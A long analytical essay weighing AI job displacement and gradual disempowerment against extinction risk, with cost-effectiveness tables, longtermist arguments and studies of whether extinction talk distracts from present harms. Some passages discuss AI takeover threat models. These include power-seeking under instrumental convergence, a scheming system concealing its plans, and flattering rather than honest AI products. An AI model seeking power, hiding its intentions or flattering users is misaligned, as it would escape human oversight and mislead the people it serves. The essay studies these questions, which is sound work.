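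The paper accepts that economic growth reduces how much those in control need to care about people. An owner or an AI that cared only slightly might still let people have a tiny share of a vast economy. But those in control would still need to care somewhat, because even a tiny share takes up land and energy that someone could use for something else.

Voting rights are the best reason to doubt that people in a working democracy would be left to starve. They protect less well against relative disempowerment, since voters may willingly hand over one decision after another. They also do little for people now living under a dictatorship.

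### AI that does what people want

Some critics think that solving alignment would largely solve this problem too. If everyone had an honest AI adviser much cleverer than themselves, it would warn them that they were losing control and help them prevent it. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong selfish reasons to cooperate if they knew they were about to lose everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that letting AI make decisions isn't necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that had their interests at heart might govern better.

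But an obedient AI is not necessarily wise. Another participant in the online discussion pointed out that people have conflicting wishes. Someone may want a secure future but not want to think about it, and an AI that respects the second wish may let them drift into disaster. Companies could also find that flattering products sell better than honest ones. Companies and governments own most of the powerful AI, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that a system that faithfully serves a company's interests will help the company replace its workers.

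The critics' case is stronger when the danger is death or destitution, because very few people would knowingly accept either and honest AI would make the danger hard to miss. Many people wouldn't mind a comfortable dependence, so the case is weaker there. The critics' reply also depends on developers solving alignment, which nobody has done yet.

### Resistance, and whether it would come in time

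Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their livelihoods rarely stay passive. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička notes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also points out that American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. He expects countries to diverge, too. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might absorb the shock better than the United States, which makes a loss of control everywhere at once less likely.

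Jedlička is a little hard on Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, but he is right that neither account includes much about politics. His examples don't prove that resistance works. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the machines stayed in use. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defence. Conflict between that bloc and AI's opponents could even cause the shock that Kasirzadeh fears.

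Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to keep a potential revolution under control. That would matter only if governments automated their police and armies before most people became angry enough to act. AI is now much better at office work than physical work. If it stays that way for a while, people will become angry about lost jobs while governments still depend on human police and soldiers.

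A slow process should also leave time to respond. The critic of gradual disempowerment thinks people will understand the problem better once it has begun, so would leave most of the work until later. That is reasonable if people can see the damage and still undo it.

But gradual harms can be hard to see. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that such harms have many causes and no single dramatic moment, and that researchers have to choose what to measure and for how long. Their examples concern conversations with chatbots, but the same problems arise in studying the job market. After nearly four years of payroll records, economists still disagree about whether AI has reduced the hiring of beginners.

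Estimates of the overall danger vary partly because people count different outcomes. One participant in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* put the chance at about 40%, but that figure included an extreme concentration of power among humans, which the paper's critics also consider a serious risk. The main disagreement is about whether the people holding that power would eventually lose control too. There is no evidence on that yet.

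### Which economic harms would matter

If the link holds, someone who cares only about existential risk has reason to care about some economic harms, but not in proportion to how many people they hurt. Suppose AI displaces two million clerks, most of whom find worse-paid work. This would cause a great deal of suffering but hardly change who controls the country. Replacing 50,000 soldiers, police officers and senior officials with machines would barely affect the unemployment rate, but it could remove one of the main restraints on a bad government. Whittlestone therefore suggests that some jobs may be worth reserving for humans because of the power that goes with them. She also points out that a basic income would support people without work but wouldn't by itself give them power.

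The accumulative hypothesis links a wider range of harms to existential risk, because anything that leaves a society poorer, angrier or less trusting could make a disaster harder to survive. This weaker link could hold even if gradual disempowerment never happened. But it would justify giving job loss a high priority only if spending money on it reduced existential risk by a large amount compared with spending the same money on preventing pandemics or making AI safer, and nobody has estimated how they compare.

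If neither link holds, the harm to workers, such as losing a career at 50 and dying early, is just as great. The case for helping them would then have to rest on that harm rather than on any risk to humanity's future.

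## Does the possibility of extinction outweigh every smaller harm?

Extinction would kill everyone, so it would be worse than any loss of work. But how much effort each danger deserves also depends on how likely it is, what an extra dollar would achieve against it, and whether some people have a right to help even when the money could do more good elsewhere.

### The argument from future generations

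The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The second would kill only slightly more people, but he thought it many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. His comparison helped inspire longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad) describes this as roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

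In his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimated the expected value of slightly reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe. He took what he considered a conservative case, in which a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With lifespans of 100 years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point would then have an expected gain of 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million lives.

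By this reckoning, the possibility of extinction outweighs almost any present harm. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, disputes such arguments, but cites an estimate that early programmes to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved. Malaria bed nets, one of the cheapest ways to save lives today, cost about $5,000 per life saved.

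The argument is that every life has the same weight, whenever someone lives it, and that the future could contain vastly more lives than the present. This doesn't imply that an unemployed person's suffering is trivial. Bostrom suggested that altruists should maximise the probability of a future without existential catastrophe, but he called this a rule of thumb and accepted that there are other moral ends.

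Taken literally, the argument may lead to unacceptable conclusions. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. A government that acted on it might cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters wouldn't tolerate that for long.

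### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and they made a case for it that doesn't depend on counting future generations. They used the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety to assess a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

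Since such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the package would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points and save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. If the whole benefit came after ten years and the government discounted it by 7% a year, it would still be worth $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive.

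The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which Shulman and Thornley estimate by judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody can check this claim, even though it sounds modest. Most of the money would also go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

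The same approach allows a comparison with job loss. The inputs here are illustrative. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then save

8.2 billion × 40 years × 0.001 = 328 million expected life-years.

Suppose another policy spares 10 million workers a loss that is as bad for each of them as losing half a year of healthy life. It saves

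10 million × 0.5 years = 5 million healthy years.

Half a year seems a reasonable guess for the average, because losing a job may shorten some people's lives by a year or more but does many others little lasting harm.

Counting only people alive today, the first policy does about 66 times as much good as the second. The two would do equal good if the first reduced the risk of extinction by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 66,000. The result isn't very sensitive to the harm per worker. Sparing 100 million workers a loss of two healthy years each would save 200 million years, still fewer than the 328 million saved by the first policy.

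### What extra effort achieves

This example leaves out the cost of each policy. Suppose a government has an extra $10 billion to spend, and $20,000 can prevent one worker from losing half a year of healthy life. The government could help 500,000 workers and save 250,000 years of healthy life. The table compares this with three guesses about how much the same money would change the risk of extinction.

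| Use of an extra $10 billion | Healthy years saved | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts extinction risk by 0.001 points | 3.28 million | $3,000 |
| Cuts extinction risk by 0.0001 points | 328,000 | $30,000 |
| Cuts extinction risk by 0.00001 points | 32,800 | $305,000 |
| Helps 500,000 workers | 250,000 | $40,000 |

Preventing extinction is the better use of the money in the first two cases but not in the third. The break-even point is about 0.00008 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1.3 million. Two people who agree on how bad extinction would be can therefore disagree about where the money should go if only one of them thinks safety research works.

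Shulman and Thornley's whole package would cost an average of about $2,000 for each year of life saved worldwide, assuming each victim of a catastrophe would have lost 40 years. An extra dollar could achieve much less than that average, because the first researchers to study a danger may find the cheap and effective precautions and leave later teams with almost nothing to add. It could also achieve more if early research opens up new approaches.

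Displaced workers wouldn't get much priority either if we judged only by healthy years per dollar. Malaria nets save a year of life for around $100, so money would go to the best opportunities in global health before it went to displaced American accountants. People who want to give job loss a high priority need either a much cheaper way of helping or an argument that doesn't rest on cost-effectiveness alone.

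### How large is the future?

If future people count too, preventing extinction becomes more valuable. Thorstad argues that longtermists exaggerate by how much, because they make three mistakes.

The first concerns the period over which risk is measured. Bostrom's tiny improvement applies to the risk over a billion years, but people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to average less than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the current risk at 15 to 20% per century, about 100,000 times higher. A tiny improvement over a billion years could therefore require an enormous improvement in every century.

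The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Someone who prevents an engineered plague saves the long-term future only if nothing else destroys it later. Thorstad re-examined a well-known estimate of what $250 billion could achieve if it reduced biological risk by 1%. In the most favourable of the estimate's three models, each year of life saved cost between 13 cents and $5. When he assumed a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200. When he also assumed that the spending made only the present century safer, it rose to between $250 and $1,000, which is more than it costs to save a year of life with malaria nets.

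Longtermists also tend to assume that the population will stay large or grow to fill the available space. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and many others. Thorstad cites a projection by the demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if this continues.

These corrections change Bostrom's figure enormously but affect the comparison with job loss much less. The table shows how far the risk of extinction would have to fall, under different assumptions about the future, to do as much good as preventing 10 million workers from each losing half a healthy year.

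| Who counts | Years of life at stake | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 328 billion | 0.0015 |
| Also 30 billion future people, each living 73 years | 2.5 trillion | 0.0002 |
| A constant 8.2 billion people, with a 20% risk of extinction each century | 4.1 trillion | 0.00012 |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 10^18 | 0.0000000005 |

Thorstad's criticism undermines the claim that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than anything else people could do. It doesn't make extinction a smaller problem than unemployment, because even on the gloomy population forecast, future people have several times as many years of life at stake as people now alive.

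Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* develops the point about other dangers with a model. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries of life. Eliminating this century's risk would then be worth at most one extra century, because later centuries would be just as dangerous as before. In this model, permanent danger weakens the case for making safety the top priority, since there is less of a future to save. People who think the world is very dangerous usually draw the opposite conclusion.

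The usual response is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then be worth 1,000 years of life for the whole population, compared with five years if the risk stayed at 20% forever. If the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, the same cut would be worth about 140 years, because humanity would probably not survive the other nine.

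AI is itself a reason to expect a safer future. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help to prevent wars and counter new weapons. Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. Defenders of the longtermist argument reply that the hypothesis only has to be possible. If there were a 1% chance of a future with 10^16 lives, the expected number would be 10^14, which would still be enormous after dividing by a hundred or a thousand. This is a good reply if one accepts multiplying very large numbers by very small probabilities.

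### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Many people aren't willing to let a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweigh everything else. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God offers a dying person a ticket for another year of happy life. The devil then offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Most people would accept. The devil repeats the offer, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life but is almost certain to be worthless.

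Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, requiring people to give up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast. It may be timid, permitting them to refuse an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Francis, in *Summary*, illustrates timidity with someone who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops.

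The paradox is a problem for both sides of the debate. It is reasonable to refuse to let astronomical stakes decide everything, but a rule that ignores all small probabilities would be absurd, because wearing a seatbelt is sensible even though a crash is unlikely. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values become huge, and that people may set it aside without being irrational. That seems fair for the devil's 50,000th offer, but it gives no guidance about where to stop.

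Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the estimated probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the choice between grants depends on how much each one changes the risk, and a particular grant may change a 5% risk by only one part in a billion. Distrust of tiny probabilities is therefore a strong objection to an argument that depends on a change of one millionth of a percentage point. It is a much weaker objection to the calculation for people now alive, where the two policies break even at 1 in 66,000. Americans have roughly a 1-in-8,000 chance of dying on the roads each year, and people consider that high enough to justify work on road safety.

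### Do people who may never exist have a claim?

Some philosophers think that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people, a view they call neutrality. It implies that an unemployed accountant has a claim on us but someone who will never exist does not. It also implies that if humanity died out painlessly, the absence of future generations would harm no one.

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would contain nothing but suffering. If that suffering is a reason not to create the child, defenders of neutrality have to explain why a possible child's happiness isn't a reason to create it. People may also have reasons to care about extinction that don't depend on the number of happy lives, such as the end of every culture and every project they hoped others would continue. And neutrality gives little reason to discount existential catastrophes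 that people survive, such as a permanent dictatorship, which would be bad for everyone living under it.

However, leaving out future people doesn't necessarily favour more caution about AI. Bostrom considers a simple choice between never developing superintelligence and launching it at once. He assumes that people have 40 years left without it, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and its medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it would increase average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33%.

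In Bostrom's further models, where AI can become safer over time, some delay is often best, but usually no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. He counts only people now alive to see where that leads, and leaves future generations for later work. Most people would also object to a gamble that could kill healthy children to give others centuries of extra life, even if it raised the average lifespan. Still, counting only people now alive supports research that makes AI safer more clearly than it supports a long delay. Anyone who wants to slow AI down for decades probably has to appeal to future generations, or doubt that AI would let people live much longer.

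### How good are the probabilities?

Nobody can use past cases to calculate the risk of extinction. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. Shulman and Thornley rely on such estimates, but note that small differences in the wording of an earlier survey shifted researchers' answers implausibly.

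*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a common argument behind the high estimates. Power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all seek it and push humanity aside. Thorstad replies that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals, but wouldn't necessarily want to rule the world. Supporters of the argument have to show that many systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

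Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show a high risk of AI overthrowing humanity. Many of the documented cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. That conversation is weak evidence, since a system that planned to seize power would be unlikely to reveal it. His stronger point is that a program that collects keys is very different from one that could overthrow humanity, and that much of the evidence for high estimates consists of arguments about systems nobody has built.

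Price thinks this kind of doubt is not enough to dismiss the risk. The worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. No large trial could have settled the matter before managers had to decide whether to launch. With billions of lives at stake, critics would have to be extremely sure that AI was safe before dismissing the risk.

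This is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. With a 10% risk of extinction, the policy to prevent it matches the one for 10 million workers if it removes 1/6,600 of the risk. With a 0.1% risk, it has to remove 1/66. With a 0.001% risk, even removing all of it wouldn't be enough. Weak evidence therefore matters most to people who already think the risk is very low.

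### Reasons to give job loss comparable priority

Harm to workers is more likely than extinction, but its expected loss can still be much smaller. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI displaces a billion workers, each of whom loses the equivalent of half a healthy year. The expected loss is 150 million years. Even a 1% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 3.3 billion years for people now alive. The two losses are equal only if the chance of extinction is about 1 in 2,200, which is far below most published estimates.

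The gap also remains when we account for smaller harms arriving sooner. Governments often give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year, the highest rate that Shulman and Thornley mention, a benefit has to be about 62 years away before its weight falls by a factor of 66. Most people who worry about extinction from AI expect the danger much sooner than that. The timing of a harm does affect how soon a policy is needed, because a worker who loses a home next year can't wait ten years for help.

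A stronger argument compares the benefits to each individual instead of adding them up across everyone. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points gives each living person about 15 extra days of expected life, while the policy for workers gives each person it helps about 180. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that morality should compare people's claims one by one in roughly this way. Many people share this intuition, since they wouldn't let one person die to cure any number of headaches.

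But if extinction happened, each victim would lose 40 years, not 15 days. Philosophers who reject adding up harms across people disagree about whether to judge a claim by the risk someone runs or by what eventually happens to them. On the second view, the victims of extinction have by far the stronger claim. Being identifiable doesn't strengthen displaced workers' claim much. Rescuers will spend millions to free a trapped miner whom everyone has seen on television, when the same money could prevent more deaths through better inspections. Some philosophers think this is a proper response to a person in need, while others think it is a bias. But workers whom AI has yet to displace are just as anonymous as the people whom inspections would save.

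Fairness is a better reason to help displaced workers. If AI makes a society richer by making some of its members poorer, it seems wrong for those who benefit to keep all the gains. This holds even if the losses are small compared with extinction.

People who lose their work have a stronger claim to compensation when the losses are sudden and concentrated, and when they depend on public choices. One objection to compensation is that markets take away people's livelihoods all the time, and few people think a bakery that loses its customers to a better one should be compensated. But the baker took a business risk and can usually find other work. A translator who trained for years before AI systems existed may find her whole profession shrinking, partly because of systems that learned from translators' work. Governments also influence how quickly firms automate, for example by taxing wages more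 heavily than machines.

Those who cause a harm also have a special responsibility for it. A factory that poisons a river can't refuse to clean it up on the grounds that malaria nets would save more lives. Thorstad lists duties of repair among the possible reasons to put present obligations ahead of future welfare. With AI, the duty might fall on the firm that replaces its staff, the company that sells the system, the customers who enjoy lower prices, or the government that taxes all of them. Dividing responsibility among them is hard, and a charity that played no part in the harm has no special duty under this argument.

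Fairness and responsibility also count against risking extinction. A farmer who has never used AI and owns no shares in it would die along with the people who built it, without having had any say. These arguments imply that the makers of AI have a duty both to compensate workers and to avoid endangering everyone, and they give no reason to neglect one duty for the other.

The last argument is that people can find out whether help for workers is effective. A government could offer wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job, in some regions but not others. After a few years, it could compare the regions to see whether the insurance made displaced workers better off, then improve the scheme or drop it. Measures to prevent extinction can't be tested by comparing regions in this way, because extinction would affect all of them. Researchers can test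 safety methods on existing AI systems, but they can't be sure that the methods will work on much more capable ones.

Feedback makes spending more effective over time and helps avoid wasting money on theories that turn out wrong. But it can lead people to work on whatever they can measure. A well-tested scheme that helps a few thousand people may still do less good than an uncertain attempt to protect billions.

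### Do displaced workers already have enough advocates?

People who put extinction first often reply that labour ministries, trade unions and thousands of economists already work on labour harms. In a crowded field, others have probably taken the best opportunities, so another researcher or another million dollars adds less. They call a problem neglected if few people work on it relative to its size. Shulman and Thornley cite a $20 million US National Science Foundation grant programme for AI safety research. Governments spend far more on unemployment benefits and training.

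This is a serious argument about where new money should go, especially for a small charity. An extra $10 million would make little difference to a national benefits system, but it could pay for dozens of safety researchers for a year.

The case for leaving these harms to existing institutions is less convincing if those institutions are failing. In the United States, they didn't make up for the losses of most regions hit by Chinese imports, and unemployment insurance rarely helps graduates who have never had a job. Unions protect their members, but many of the office workers most exposed to AI don't belong to one. Some problems can therefore be neglected even in a field where many people work. For example, researchers still lack detailed employment records, which would cost little compared with benefit payments and could settle disputes that have lasted for years.

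A problem can also stop being neglected. If governments and companies spent many billions on AI safety, an extra dollar there would achieve less than it does now. An extra dollar for workers might achieve more if AI displaced more of them than existing services could help. The reply about ministries and unions therefore concerns where to spend the next few million dollars, and it doesn't show that one harm matters less than the other.

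### Three meanings of comparable priority

People who say that economic harms deserve priority comparable to extinction risk may mean any of three things. They may mean that the expected harm to workers matters as much morally as the risk of extinction. They may mean that each problem should get an equal share of the next dollar or hour of work. Or they may want governments, researchers and AI companies to always give economic harms some attention and money.

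None of these claims implies any of the others. A cheap cure for a mild illness can deserve funding before an expensive treatment for a deadly one, so two problems can differ greatly in importance and still deserve similar spending. Equally important problems can deserve very different amounts if money helps solve only one. The table shows which arguments support which claim.

| Argument | Equal moral importance | Equal marginal spending | A place on the agenda |
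|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and nearness | Only if extinction is very unlikely | Only if help is cheap and effective | Yes |
| Comparing individuals' claims | Yes, if claims depend on the risk each person runs | Not by itself | Yes |
| Fairness and responsibility | No | Only for those who gain or cause the harm | Yes |
| Feedback | No | Yes, if it makes help much more effective | Yes |

Of the three views, the hardest to defend is that smaller harms matter as much morally as extinction. Counting only people alive today excludes the astronomical number of possible future people, but extinction still matters far more unless it is very unlikely. Someone can consistently hold the equal-importance view if they think extinction is that unlikely, or if they refuse to add up harms to different people.

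The case for equal marginal spending depends on reliable estimates of how much safety research reduces the risk of extinction and how much a given policy helps displaced workers, and only the second can realistically be obtained. The answer may also differ between a foundation that can pay for either and a labour ministry whose job is to help workers.

Giving job loss some attention is much easier to justify than giving it equal priority, because it doesn't have to be as bad as extinction. Fairness and responsibility are reason enough, even for someone certain that extinction matters more. Price likewise asks why people shouldn't care about both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI, since good regulation has to deal with both. A government with thousands of officials can assign some to unemployment and others to the dangers of advanced AI, but a charity with five employees may have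 to choose.

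## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk takes concern or resources away from present harms. Legislators can hold only so many hearings, and foundations have limited money. A campaign to prevent extinction could therefore hurt workers by using attention and money that would otherwise have gone to them, even if the campaigners don't think job loss is trivial.

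### The accusation

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Nature published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise its argument that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The editorial also objected that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender similarly urged readers of Scientific American in 2023 to focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

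AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people, set out the fullest version of this argument in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that long-term risks exist and that future people matter. They object to weighing harms by the number of future lives at stake, because no present harm can then outweigh extinction. Human rights also get too little weight, they argue, because nobody can convert dignity into a large enough number. They think concern for the present and for the far future could coexist, but that "one framework is designed to override the other".

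This criticism applies to people who set priorities solely by the astronomical number of future lives at stake. It doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extinction, because the case for prevention can also rest on people now alive. Someone who accepts that version should move money to helping workers whenever it would do more good there. Whether concern about extinction has drawn attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one group to another. Headlines about extinction might make the public care less about jobs. Donors and young researchers might abandon the study of present harms. Legislators might write rules for machines that don't exist yet, and companies might talk about extinction to look responsible while avoiding blame for what their products do now.

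### What headlines do to public concern

Only the effect on public concern has had a proper experimental test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

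Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

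The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually want this figure below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would be expected to pass an unadjusted test by luck.

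| Opinion | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
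| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In the first study, it also made them more inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harm, perhaps because any bad news about AI makes it look more dangerous. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They considered job losses, bias and misinformation among the most pressing risks.

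One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The fall was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who has just read about extinction may well find a biased hiring program less serious by comparison.

But the effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it would be hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Half of the participants in the second study were British, though, and the third included only Americans, so Britons may react differently.

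Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. And people who rate each harm separately can rate them all highly, but a government can't give every harm a large share of its budget. Suppose a parliamentary committee has always spent its 20 days a year for AI on jobs, bias and fraud. If stories about extinction persuade it to spend eight of those days on runaway machines, it will spend 40% less time on present harms, even if every voter has become more worried about both.

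### Money, laws and official agendas

There is much less evidence on budgets and laws. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. This took money from displaced workers only if they would otherwise have received it, and a donor who worries about existential risk might otherwise have spent it on preventing pandemics. Crowding out is more plausible in public research budgets, where a ministry that starts a programme on controlling advanced AI may have to cut another programme on AI.

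Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and online searches for the subject had held steady or grown. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse of interest, but the analysis covers only the start of the debate.

Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. If American lawmakers had been preoccupied with extinction, one would have expected the opposite. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the facts about the order and the bills are easy to check.

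Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the economy only gradually, once argued that attention to extinction distracts from present harms, but in 2025 he said he had been wrong. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, although they generally don't want to work together.

The critics also have some evidence. Müller and Spielkamp describe a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is real influence, but it would be a distraction only if Heinrich had neglected other harms as a result.

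International meetings and reports provide a better example. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus because they think international meetings should deal with global problems, just as climate summits deal with warming rather than local air pollution. But job loss crosses borders too. When the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, it dropped its coverage of bias and privacy but kept its coverage of jobs. The little evidence there is suggests that an official agenda can exclude some present harms, but that it has not yet excluded the effects on jobs.

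### Do companies use extinction as cover?

Some critics think the warnings are meant to distract. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collected early reactions to the extinction statement, including that of the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who called it "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that it was really about slowing or misdirecting the European Union's AI Act.

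Müller and Spielkamp explain why AI companies might be comfortable talking about extinction. If AI stays under control, a company keeps its profits, and if AI causes extinction, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without paying for any harm it is doing today, but a rule on wages or data could cost it money next year.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation, because governments may believe the warning and regulate. They also cite a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. If the allegation is true, the company was trying to limit talk of danger.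 Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this growth more simply than fear of extinction does.

These replies are convincing against the broad conspiracy theory but less so against the charge of ordinary opportunism. A company can sincerely fear a distant danger and still prefer discussing it to discussing a lawsuit over its training data. But the record on job loss doesn't fit the theory very well. Amodei, whose company's leaders signed the extinction statement, has also given the most widely reported warning about unemployment. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Altman's old remark about extinction led directly to a question about jobs.

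### What makes people want to act

If the public cares more about jobs than about extinction, campaigners might do better to talk about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which least likely. Participants saw each message about three times on average, so the researchers could rank the messages by how often people chose them for each answer.

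Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to it, ranking it fourth out of six themes.

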